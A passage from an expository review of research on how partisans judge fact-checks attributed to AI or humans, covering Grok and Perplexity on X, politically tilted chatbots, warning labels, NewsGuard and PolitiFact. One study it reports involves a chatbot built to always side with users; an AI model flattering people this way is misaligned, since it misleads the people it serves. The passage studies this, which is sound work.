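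The researchers also had six AI models simulate the participants. All six predicted that the milder words would work, and three wrongly predicted a backlash among liberals in the second experiment. A company that relied on simulated partisans to check whether its verdicts seemed fair could make the same mistakes.

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from three web browsers and used an AI model to label their slant. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received less biased summaries, and almost all neutral articles stayed neutral. But the browsers toned down 41% of articles favourable to Republicans and only 23% of those hostile to Republicans. Xia and colleagues think this may reflect how the original articles expressed their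 views, but a Republican could reasonably ask for evidence of that.

They measured the summaries but not readers' reactions, so it remains unknown whether partisans on either side would find the summaries fairer. A mild tone also doesn't guarantee a neutral effect. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI-written summaries of history shifted readers' political opinions even when the facts were accurate and the questions behind them neutral.

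## Experiments that vary who is said to have done the checking

In the experiments with CNN and Fox News, the name on an identical report changed how biased it seemed. Other researchers have tried something similar with fact-checks, showing everyone the same verdict but telling some people that a human checker reached it and others that an AI did. If partisans distrust checkers because people take sides, they might object less to a machine.

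### Two beliefs about machines

The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are more objective and accurate than people. Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, credit the idea to the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar. People online face more information than they can examine, so they judge it by rules of thumb. When they see a sign that a machine produced something, they apply their assumptions about machines to it. One common assumption is that machines have no politics. Wischnewski and Krämer asked their participants whether work done by a machine is objective, error-free, unbiased and accurate. The average answer was 3.8 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), just below the midpoint, so the belief is far from universal.

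People can also believe that machines lack human judgment. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this belief the negative machine heuristic in *When an AI Says It Is False*. They showed 291 American adults simulated social media posts that either an AI or human fact-checkers had supposedly flagged as false. Some people saw evidence contradicting the post, some saw a note about its suspicious wording, and some got no explanation. People's trust in the checker depended on how strongly each of the two beliefs came to mind. People understood the evidence better than the notes about wording, but the evidence was also more likely to make them think that machines lack judgment.

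Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports that participants tended to trust AI more to scan posts for warning signs and people more to piece evidence together. These two beliefs offset each other, so neither kind of checker was trusted more overall. Liao thinks this explains why studies that simply compare AI with human checkers get inconsistent results.

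### Smaller partisan gaps

The most encouraging result for AI fact-checking comes from an experiment by Myojung Chung and colleagues, summarised by the Institute for Public Relations. They showed 645 Americans a post containing misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a fact-check correcting it. They labelled the fact-check as the work of human experts, an AI, a crowd of users, or experts working with an AI. Partisans rated a fact-check as less credible when it cleared the other party of a false charge. This bias was significantly weaker when the fact-check was attributed to an AI or a crowd, but it persisted when the fact-check was attributed to experts, alone or with an AI.

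A partisan gap can shrink because people who dislike a verdict trust it more, or because people who like it trust it less. Average credibility ratings were 3.89 for AI, 3.86 for experts and 3.66 for the crowd, and only the difference between AI and the crowd was statistically significant. If about as many readers liked the verdicts as disliked them, the AI label probably had both effects, since the gap narrowed while the average hardly changed. The crowd label may have narrowed the gap mostly by making readers who liked the verdicts trust them less.

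Wischnewski and Krämer had participants read a short article for or against gender-neutral language in German, with a byline naming either a journalist or a news algorithm. A person had written both articles. The researchers excluded people with no opinion on the issue, which left 394 participants. Their regression implies that, when the byline named a journalist, readers who agreed with the article rated it about 1.4 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale than readers who disagreed. When the byline named an algorithm, the gap was about 0.7 points. It narrowed because readers who agreed trusted the article less, which is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Readers who disagreed trusted it no more than they did under a journalist's byline.

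Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang had similarly reported in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2023) that AI and user-consensus labels weakened partisan bias in judging fact-checks about COVID-19, compared with an expert label. Describing a later study of AI fact-checkers that Moon worked on with Lee Ann Kahlor, the University of Florida says AI may seem both objective and flawed, which could prompt readers to question a fact-check instead of asking whether it suits their side. This could reduce partisan bias without making anyone trust the checker more, much as in the German experiment.

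### Less biased, but not always more trusted

An AI byline can also weaken the hostile media effect. In one online experiment, partisans on a disputed issue read a news story attributed to an AI journalist. The byline triggered the machine heuristic, which was associated with seeing less bias in the story, especially among people with the most extreme attitudes. The experimenters assigned the byline but not readers' beliefs about machines, so the link between the heuristic and perceived bias is less certain than the byline's effect on the heuristic.

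However, seeming unbiased is not enough to earn trust. Participants in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones but trusted the humans more. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that an "AI-generated" label made people doubt headlines even when they were true or written by humans. A reader may think that a machine is impartial but doubt its competence.

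Chae and Tewksbury, in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people. They presented fact-checks as written by a human, written entirely by an AI, or written by a human and found by an AI. The checks helped people tell true claims from false ones in all three cases, even people who did not already have a favourable opinion of AI. Republicans also saw less political bias in a fact-check when they were told that an AI had played a part, though not consistently. This effect would make sense if their main complaint is about the people who do the checking.

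In another experiment, partisans seem to have ignored an automated fact-checker without accusing it of bias. Participants in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* expected the checker to be right about 70% of the time. Afterwards, their opinion of how biased it was depended on how much they trusted AI and had no significant relation to their stance on the issue. But their stance strongly predicted whether they believed the misinformation it had corrected. Because they expected the checker to be wrong about 30% of the time, they could decide that this correction was one of the errors. A survey that asked only whether the checker was biased would have overstated how widely it was accepted.

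### Effects in one political camp

Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, tested what people do with labelled posts. She showed 1,450 Republicans fictional posts endorsing statements Donald Trump had actually made, most of them false. Some posts carried a label from an AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes, and others had none. Participants could react to each post, repost it or comment on it.

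Overall, the labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. The AI labels worked best and reliably outperformed those from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than either fact-checkers or other users, but her experiment did not measure that. It also counted both angry and approving comments on false posts as engagement. She cites a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information, and thinks the question was worth revisiting because so many people now use AI in daily life.

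Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher found an advantage for AI in the opposite camp, with AI fact-checks reducing belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. CU Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes their two experiments, in which 370 social media users in the United States and Britain read true and false stories from the news of 2020 and 2022 on subjects such as vaccines, immigration and taxes. Conservatives responded about equally to both kinds of fact-check and relied more on the reputation of the outlet behind the story. Thatcher thinks conservatives trust people because people are familiar and predictable, while progressives perhaps trust the technology. Dividing 370 people by country, politics and type of label leaves small groups, so this difference between the camps needs a larger test.

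*Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?* (2026) found that crediting a fact-check to an AI did not make it more effective, even among people who believed strongly in the machine heuristic. Its 526 participants saw a political influencer attack a news outlet on social media, and then a fact-check of the attack. People who shared the influencer's politics judged the post more favourably and the fact-checker less favourably. Explaining how the checker had worked narrowed the partisan gap in the checker's credibility. If that result holds up elsewhere, it is useful to anyone who issues verdicts, because human and AI checkers can both explain their methods.

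A chatbot may even be more persuasive when people think it is human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people debated a health conspiracy theory with the same chatbot under the same instructions, but some thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a social worker in training. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 14 points more than a control group's, compared with about 8 points more for those who knew they were talking to an AI.

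### Naming the AI

Most of these labels mentioned only "AI" or "an algorithm". People in daily life use products with names and owners, and on the social network X they can summon two of them in public by tagging their accounts in a reply. One is Musk's Grok, and the other is Perplexity, an AI search service. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected the English-language requests for fact-checks that users sent to either between February and September 2025. The September 2026 revision of their paper counts 1,555,275 of them, according to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*

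Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. But users from both parties more often questioned posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. So Grok's verdicts did not simply favor the party whose members used it most. Users chose which posts to question, so the ratings don't measure how accurate each party's posts are in general.

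In the February 2026 version of the paper, the two bots gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts both rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. On the remaining third, at least one presumably gave a mixed or uncertain verdict. Wack and Warren found higher agreement when they gave 600 of Grok's cases to a Perplexity model and counted only those it could resolve. The model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. So the bots differ partly in when they give a definite verdict, but they still contradict each other often enough for a partisan to choose the one that gives the preferred answer.

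For the September revision, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok 3, the model tested, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. In the earlier version, which used 100 posts, the figures were 57.7% for Perplexity and 64.0% for the fact-checkers. By this measure Grok was nearly as good as another professional, but the professionals' own agreement was low. If a truthfulness evaluation used posts like these, it would be hard to write an answer key that even experts accepted.

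Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When the researchers disclosed which model had written the check, responses to Grok differed by party, but responses to Perplexity did not. Presumably Republicans, who ask Grok for help more often, gave its verdicts more weight and Democrats gave them less.

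Perplexity's users on X lean Democratic, so a partisan following is apparently not enough to make a name divisive. Musk's fame is a more likely cause of division. Many people know him and his politics, but probably few could name anyone at Perplexity. Perplexity may be too little known to divide people, like Poynter.org among the organisations that might flag false posts.

A well-known AI system can still persuade readers about news that doesn't suit their politics. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) compared credibility labels from ChatGPT with labels from GroundNews, a service that compares news coverage. Overall, GroundNews labels increased the perceived accuracy of headlines slightly more than ChatGPT's did. But they worked well only on headlines that suited the reader's politics, while ChatGPT's worked about equally well on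 all headlines. ChatGPT's advantage may be fragile, since *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that a short warning of bias made it less persuasive.

### How people use Grok's verdicts

Partisans could learn over time whether a judge is fair, as the reader in the worked example did, but only if they come back for more verdicts. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the twelve weeks after it became available in conversations on X in March 2025. About 18% of the exchanges were requests to verify something, and 38% touched on politics. Of the users in the sample, 76.8% appeared only once. Some of them will have asked Grok other questions that the sample missed, but most had probably seen too few of its verdicts to judge whether it favoured a side.

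Few people see the verdicts that others receive. Bobek and colleagues report that Grok's replies usually reach small audiences, and in another sample half had 20 views or fewer after two days. Partisans tend to be less suspicious when the audience is small, so their reactions to these replies may be a poor guide to how they would react to a published ranking of chatbots.

Wack and Warren sampled 10% of the replies from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok questions such as "is this true", or 47,899 replies. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated the post true 51.4% of the time. They calculate that only 8% of professional fact-checkers' published verdicts are "true". Fact-checkers mostly choose to examine claims that turn out false, while Grok answers whatever people ask. Community Notes cannot display a note confirming a post, although users had written 2,981 such notes on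 the posts in the sample.

People who ask Grok thus get a much more varied set of verdicts than readers of fact-checks do. A person who asks because she doubts a post learns about half the time that her doubts were mistaken. (By the researchers' count, about a quarter of the queries were rhetorical or contained no real question, and excluding them raised the share of true verdicts slightly, to 53.2%.) This mix could help Grok seem fair, because it can confirm a party's claims as well as reject them. Fact-checkers who almost always say "false" can please a party only by rejecting its opponents' claims. Wack and Warren did not observe whether users accepted the answers, so this is a guess.

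Grok's answers give users little help in checking them. Only 30% named a source or included a link, 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. In the experiment with the influencer's attack on a news outlet, explaining the process narrowed the partisan gap in the checker's credibility. If the same is true of Grok, explaining its process more often would be an easy way to make it more acceptable to Democrats.

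Grok's name divides partisans, and its popularity may also be drawing users away from Community Notes. That system was designed for partisan disagreement and requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project activity on Community Notes. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also noticed a decline but do not claim that Grok caused it. Bobek and colleagues see the two systems as complementary, since they mostly deal with different posts and Grok usually answers first.

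### Why the findings conflict

Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured.

| Measure | Source | AI label compared with a human one |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived bias | *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* | Less bias, but also less trust |
| Perceived bias | Chae and Tewksbury | Less bias among Republicans, in some cases |
| Credibility | Institute for Public Relations | Smaller partisan gap, similar average |
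| Credibility | Wischnewski and Krämer | Smaller gap, because readers who agreed trusted it less |
| Effectiveness of the fact-check | *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?* | No improvement |
| Belief in false news | CU Boulder | Less belief, mainly among progressives |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* | Smaller fall in belief |
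| Engagement with false posts | Hegemann | Less engagement among Republicans |

Participants tend to rate machine checkers as less biased than human ones, as the machine heuristic predicts. The advantage is less consistent for trust, belief or behaviour, because these also depend on whether people think the machine is competent. A person could even consider an AI checker fair and accurate and still object to letting it decide.

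The experiments' dates explain less of the difference in their results. Growing familiarity with AI could explain why AI labels backfired among Republicans in 2020 but worked among them in Hegemann's more recent experiment. It doesn't easily explain why the 2022 and 2023 experiments had already found smaller partisan gaps under AI labels, or why the 2026 experiment with the influencer found no benefit. Experiments can also be published long after the fieldwork. "AI" used to be an abstraction for most participants, though, and it now clearly makes many of them think of a particular product they use or a company they dislike.

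The difference between a generic label and a brand may matter most in future. An experiment that uses the label "checked by AI" tests a stereotype about machines, but someone who reads "checked by Grok" can draw on opinions of Musk, Grok's earlier answers and what her friends say about it. The evidence for a partisan split over a named AI checker still comes mainly from one experiment, but Republicans and Democrats also divide between Grok and Perplexity on X, which fits that result. Preferring one brand can also be reasonable, since the bots give different answers.

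### AI graders and AI systems

Truthfulness evaluations already use AI graders, but people choose the subjects and sources before a model grades the replies, so the most accurate label credits people and AI together. In Chung's experiment, partisan bias persisted under that label and one other, so evaluation makers may not be able to count on the grader's neutral image to make the score seem neutral. Liao's participants would probably have divided the work in the same way, trusting a machine to match "24.8" with "24.8" but wanting a person to weigh the evidence behind the answer key.

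The graders also have brand names. AA-Omniscience uses a Google model, and a company that used Grok to grade a test on immigration might please one party and alienate the other by naming it. With a panel of models from rival companies, no single brand would decide the grade, but every reader might find at least one brand to object to. If the company left the names out, the problem would return once a journalist asked which models it had used.

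An AI grader also differs from the fact-checkers in these experiments because it judges other machines rather than claims made by people. Someone who thinks machines are objective has as much reason to trust the chatbot being tested as the grader. A high score confirms what she already thought, but a low one means that one of the two machines is wrong, and she can't use the machine heuristic to decide which. Someone who thinks machines lack judgment may dismiss both. An experimenter could test these reactions by attributing the same low score for a chatbot to an unnamed AI, to Grok and to a university panel, then asking members of both parties whether they believed the score and which way it leaned.

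## Whether distrusted verdicts still change beliefs

People who say they distrust fact-checkers still tend to believe a headline less after fact-checkers label it false. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) summarises 21 experiments by Cameron Martel and David Rand. In 2021 and 2022, they showed 14,133 Americans true and false news posts. Some participants, chosen at random, saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false posts, and the rest saw none. Ten experiments measured how accurate participants thought the posts were, and 11 measured their willingness to share them.

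On average, the warnings reduced belief in the labelled posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%, or about half and two thirds of the average effects.

Martel and Rand measured trust with eight questions, such as how often professional fact-checkers can be trusted to check the news fairly. In a separate survey of 1,000 people, those further to the right politically reported less trust. The gap between the parties was wider among people who knew more about the news and scored higher on analytic thinking. The answers also predicted who would choose to see warning labels in a later task.

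The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gives five possible reasons why labels work on people who distrust the labellers. Some participants may have exaggerated their distrust out of party loyalty. Some may have worried about their reputation if they shared a post marked false, which would explain why distrust weakened the labels' effect on sharing less than their effect on belief. A warning may have prompted people to look again and notice other signs that a post was dubious. People may have accepted that one post was false while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers. Or they may have considered fact-checkers competent but biased in choosing what to check.

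If the last explanation is right, people's reactions to labels on single posts are a poor guide to how they would treat a score for a whole AI system. Someone who thinks fact-checkers are accurate but unfairly target her party can believe every label and still reject a tally of each party's falsehoods, because the tally depends on which statements the fact-checkers chose to check. An AI system's score also depends on which questions it is asked.

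People can also believe a verdict more while becoming more suspicious of the judge, as the reader in the worked example did.

### Fact-checkers with declared politics

The fact-checkers in those experiments presented themselves as neutral. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) used two invented ones that were openly partisan. Some participants read that the "Blue Fact-Checker" leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements false. Others read the reverse about a "Red Fact-Checker", and a third group had no fact-checker. The 110 liberals and 106 conservatives then rated the accuracy of six real and six false headlines on a scale from 1 to 7. Both fact-checkers attached identical warnings to the false headlines.

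Without a warning, people gave false headlines that suited their own politics an average rating of 4.2. The average was 2.6 with a warning from their own side's fact-checker and 2.8 with a warning from the other side's. The difference between 2.6 and 2.8 was not significant, but with about 70 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

For false headlines that suited the other side, only the other side's fact-checker made a significant difference, lowering the average from 2.4 to 1.8. A liberal fact-checker that rejects a story favourable to liberals is ruling against its own camp, which a biased fact-checker would rarely do. However, when the researchers analysed liberals and conservatives separately, the effect was significant only among conservatives. Earlier findings also conflict. Lee and colleagues cite work by Berinsky in which corrections from unlikely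 sources were more persuasive, and work by Swire and colleagues in which they generally were not.

The Blue and Red fact-checkers were new to participants, who had no past verdicts to resent and had never heard a politician attack either fact-checker. The experiment therefore probably understates the resistance that a well-known partisan judge would meet.

### Chatbots built to lean left or right

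He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested partisan AI judges on 705 Americans. They built two chatbots from the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, and instructed one to reflect left-leaning principles and the other right-leaning ones. Each could search news outlets only on its own side. Both could also search independent fact-checkers such as Snopes, and had to cite them where possible. Every reply began with a verdict of "true", "false" or "unverifiable".

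Participants rated how much they trusted eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. They then discussed each headline with one of two chatbots and rated it again. In the first experiment, 412 people used one chatbot for four headlines and the other chatbot for the other four. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. The researchers never told participants which way the chatbots leaned, but named outlets that each would consult, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Breitbart and Fox News for the other. Most people worked out the leanings correctly.

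| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Average change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts moved people in the right direction by about a point, and the chatbot's politics usually made little difference. The exception was true headlines that were far from the reader's own politics. In the first experiment's regression, each extra point of political distance that readers perceived between themselves and the chatbot changed the gain in trust by

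0.099 − 0.051 × (distance between reader and headline)

with distances measured on a seven-point political scale. For a headline four points away from the reader, this comes to about −0.1. A chatbot that seemed four points further away would then raise trust by about 0.4 points less. For headlines close to the reader's politics, He and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared near and distant chatbots directly.

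Suppose the right-leaning chatbot confirms a true story that is good for Republicans. A liberal reader has some reason to discount that verdict, since a biased chatbot would have said the same. She would have as much reason to discount the chatbot's verdict when it calls a story that is good for Democrats false, but the researchers found no such pattern for false headlines. Readers seem to have reacted to the chatbots' politics less than a careful sceptic would.

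Wrong verdicts also affected readers' trust. Calling a true headline false lowered trust in it about as much as calling it true raised it. Readers who distrust the makers of an answer key might therefore still come to believe its mistakes.

The study had no control group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot in between, so some of the change could come from second thoughts or from a feeling that the researchers expected a new answer. Second thoughts alone wouldn't explain why people lost trust in true headlines that a chatbot had wrongly rejected, but a wish to cooperate with the researchers might.

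An earlier experiment found AI fact-checks much less useful, largely because the AI was worse. In March 2023, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people 40 political headlines with fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5 (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024). ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other 13. Its fact-checks did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. A year later, the researchers tested fact-checks written by people. These added 18 percentage points to the gap between the share of true headlines that participants believed and the share of false ones.

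ChatGPT's mistakes changed what people believed. When it called a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline fell by about 13 percentage points, and when it gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, the share rose by about nine. The chatbots of 2026 were right about most true headlines and most false ones, but people in both experiments followed wrong verdicts.

### Warnings that a chatbot favours the other party

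People in He's experiments had to infer the chatbots' politics from a list of news outlets. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison told people outright that a chatbot was biased against their party. In December 2025 and January 2026 they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject. One was that tax cuts pay for themselves, and another was that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each person then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

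Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw no message. Another quarter read a general caution that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Half of this last group read a stronger warning that added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read that he had compared Donald Trump to Hitler and donated to Democrats, and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

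Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by an average of 1.20 points among people who saw no message and by 0.86 among those who saw the strong warning. The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the milder partisan warning reduced it by 23%. Among people who saw no message, 34.4% abandoned the belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strong warning.

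The general caution, which described AI systems as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth", made almost no difference. People may have heard such disclaimers too often to notice them. Being told that the system favours their opponents gave them a specific reason to doubt what it said next.

The transcripts contain some evidence of how they resisted. DiGiuseppe and Robison had an AI model compare pairs of conversations and judge which participant was more argumentative and which more dismissive. People who had seen the strong warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. The researchers think this fits motivated reasoning, but it also fits ordinary caution, since anyone who learns that an adviser may be biased has good reason to question the advice.

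The warning's effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong and weak partisans. It also did not depend on how much people had trusted AI beforehand, or on whether the mistaken belief was one their own party tends to hold. One objection is that the belief that the government must balance its budget as a household does is partly a view about what the government should do, so rejecting the economists' answer is not simply a factual error.

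These results conflict only partly with He's, because people who saw the strong warning still changed their beliefs 72% as much as those who saw no warning. Politics may have had a larger effect here because of the explicit accusation or because of the subject. People had already said they agreed with these beliefs, whereas many of the headlines were probably new to them. A politician who attacks a chatbot or a company that rates chatbots would be making an accusation much like the strong warning.

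### Choosing whom to ask

Distrust may matter most before any verdict, because it influences whom people ask. When He and colleagues let participants choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals and three quarters of moderates took the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives took the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate on true headlines, correctly confirming 80% to 86% of them, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one. But both chatbots were usually right, and both were required to consult independent fact-checkers. A partisan chatbot without that requirement could do its users more harm.

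The warning about ChatGPT also made people about 0.2 standard deviations less willing to use AI again to challenge their political and economic opinions. Experiments that require everyone to read the verdict don't measure this reluctance. Someone who distrusts fact-checkers may believe a label that a researcher shows her, yet never visit a fact-checking site or turn on a labelling tool.

People who do seek out verdicts don't always follow them. DeVerna and colleagues let one group choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-check of each headline. Those who viewed a fact-check that correctly called a headline false were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who hadn't looked. The fact-checks probably didn't cause this difference. People may have looked up headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation, and then ignored the verdict.

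### Labels on whole news sources

A truthfulness score covers everything an AI system might say, so the closest established parallel is a rating of a whole news outlet. NewsGuard, a company whose ratings were later disputed politically, employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site repeatedly publishes false content and whether it corrects errors. Its browser extension puts a green shield beside sites that score at least 60 and a red one beside the rest. In 2020, CNN and Fox News both had green shields, while the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the left-wing Daily Kos had red ones.

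*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested the extension on people's own computers. In May and June 2020, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group of Americans an incentive to install it, and most did. Three to four weeks later, they surveyed 3,337 people, with and without the extension, and had browsing records for 968.

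The labels had no detectable average effect on which sites people visited, how much they trusted the media, or whether they believed false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to detect effects of about 0.07 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.09 on browsing. The labels also had no significant effect on the quality of Republicans' news, though the study had less power to detect effects in subgroups.

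Of the people who installed the NewsGuard extension, 94% felt neutral or positive about it, although only 41% said they liked it, so distrust is not an obvious explanation. A more likely reason is that people rarely got useful information from the labels. More than 65% of those with browsing records had visited no unreliable site in the weeks before the experiment, and most spent only seconds a day on Google's results pages, where they would have seen several labels together. The shield labels also rate whole outlets and don't identify which claims are false.

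Aslett and colleagues did find an improvement among the tenth of people who had been reading the least reliable news. The average reliability score of their news rose by 5.4% while the labels were active and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the labels stopped working. This group had only about 97 people, and the researchers analyzed it separately only after finding no overall effect, so the result needs repeating.

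In Martel and Rand's experiments, people were influenced by judges they distrusted. Most NewsGuard users, by contrast, had no complaint about NewsGuard, but its verdicts hardly affected them. A chatbot's score could also have little effect, since a user who knows that the chatbot gets 22% of hard questions wrong still doesn't know whether the answer on her screen is wrong. The score might be more useful when she is choosing a chatbot.

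### Warnings, scores and seals for AI systems

No published experiment appears to have given people from both parties a verdict on whether an AI system is truthful, then measured whether they believed its answers more or less. The partisan warnings about ChatGPT concerned its political slant, not how often its answers were true. A few other experiments have tested statements about whole systems, mostly on subjects outside politics.

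In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a 2024 study of AI lie detection, people tried to detect lies and could switch from their own guess to an AI's. Those who knew how accurate the AI was benefited overall from relying on it, and they relied on it less when it would have made their judgments worse. Those who didn't know made no significant gain. People can evidently use an accuracy score sensibly, at least when they have no political reason to doubt whoever measured it.

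Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective than people who saw no banner, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the banner did not significantly reduce their certainty that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

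The contrast between trust and influence is less firm than the title suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, which is not much smaller than some of the changes in trust. The data are also compatible with a reduction of about 0.2. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not stop flattering chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

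Favourable verdicts on AI systems usually take the form of a seal or certificate. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy increased people's trust in it and their intention to use it. Labels that listed the principles behind the certificate worked better than plain ones. Seeing a certified system also made people trust uncertified ones less, so an honesty standard could hurt companies that didn't join it. For the first experiment, the researchers recruited only 128 people, most of them living in Germany, through social media and direct messages.

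*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found no general effect of seals on trust in AI systems. Trust rose only among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. In the warning-label experiments, by contrast, labels also worked on people who distrusted fact-checkers. This may be because readers can compare a label with the headline and with what they already know, but have little besides the issuer's name by which to judge a seal on an AI system. If so, a certificate of honesty would mostly reassure the party that already trusted the certifier.

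## What happened to institutions that rated truthfulness

An organization that rates truthfulness can lose business or influence without losing the public's trust. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, still publishes ratings after years of complaints that it is biased, but Meta has dropped its American fact-checkers, and NewsGuard is fighting a federal regulator in court. The federal government has also begun to set its own standards for truthful AI. Politicians, regulators and executives decided most of these outcomes, so the cases are better evidence of how powerful people treat such organizations than of whether ordinary partisans accept their verdicts. None of the outcomes depended on a published truthfulness score for an AI system.

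### Counting verdicts by party

PolitiFact's journalists choose statements by politicians and others and rate them on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Its critics often count the ratings by party. NewsBusters' *PARTISAN TILT* (2025) counts ratings of politicians and officials from June to October 2025 and finds that PolitiFact rated 52 of 62 Republican claims (84%) "Mostly False" or worse, compared with four of 21 Democratic claims (19%). Over the first ten months of the year, the figures were 110 of 130 for Republicans and 13 of 45 for Democrats. NewsBusters concludes that nobody should call PolitiFact nonpartisan.

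On the ten-month figures, the odds that a rated Republican claim came out false were 110 to 20, and the odds for a Democratic claim were 13 to 32. The Republican odds were therefore about 13.5 times as high. Three differences between the parties could contribute to that number, and they multiply:

13.5 = difference in accuracy × difference in selection × difference in grading

Republicans may say more false things. The journalists may be more inclined to pick out Republicans' false claims, or they may grade Republicans more harshly. A factor of about 2.4 for each would produce the whole gap, so a real difference in accuracy and some bias could easily coexist.

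Defenders of fact-checkers often reply that journalists look for doubtful claims rather than taking a random sample. This explains why so many Republican claims turned out false, but not the gap between the parties. If the journalists had looked equally hard for doubtful claims in both parties, most of the Democratic claims they rated should have been false too. The defence works only if the parties also differ in accuracy, as PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, believes. NewsBusters quotes him as saying that Republicans lie more and treats the remark as a sign of prejudice, but he could also have said it because it was true.

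NewsBusters has a better argument about which claims get checked. It complains that PolitiFact checked Donald Trump's description of the New York politician Zohran Mamdani as a communist but doesn't check Democrats who call Trump a fascist. A few examples can't establish a pattern, but accurate grading wouldn't fix a bias in choosing which claims to check. The count is also flawed because it sorts verdicts by speaker and not by which side they help. One of the few favourable ratings for Republicans went to Senator Rand Paul for a statement that NewsBusters itself describes as opposing Trump.

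### Second opinions from both parties

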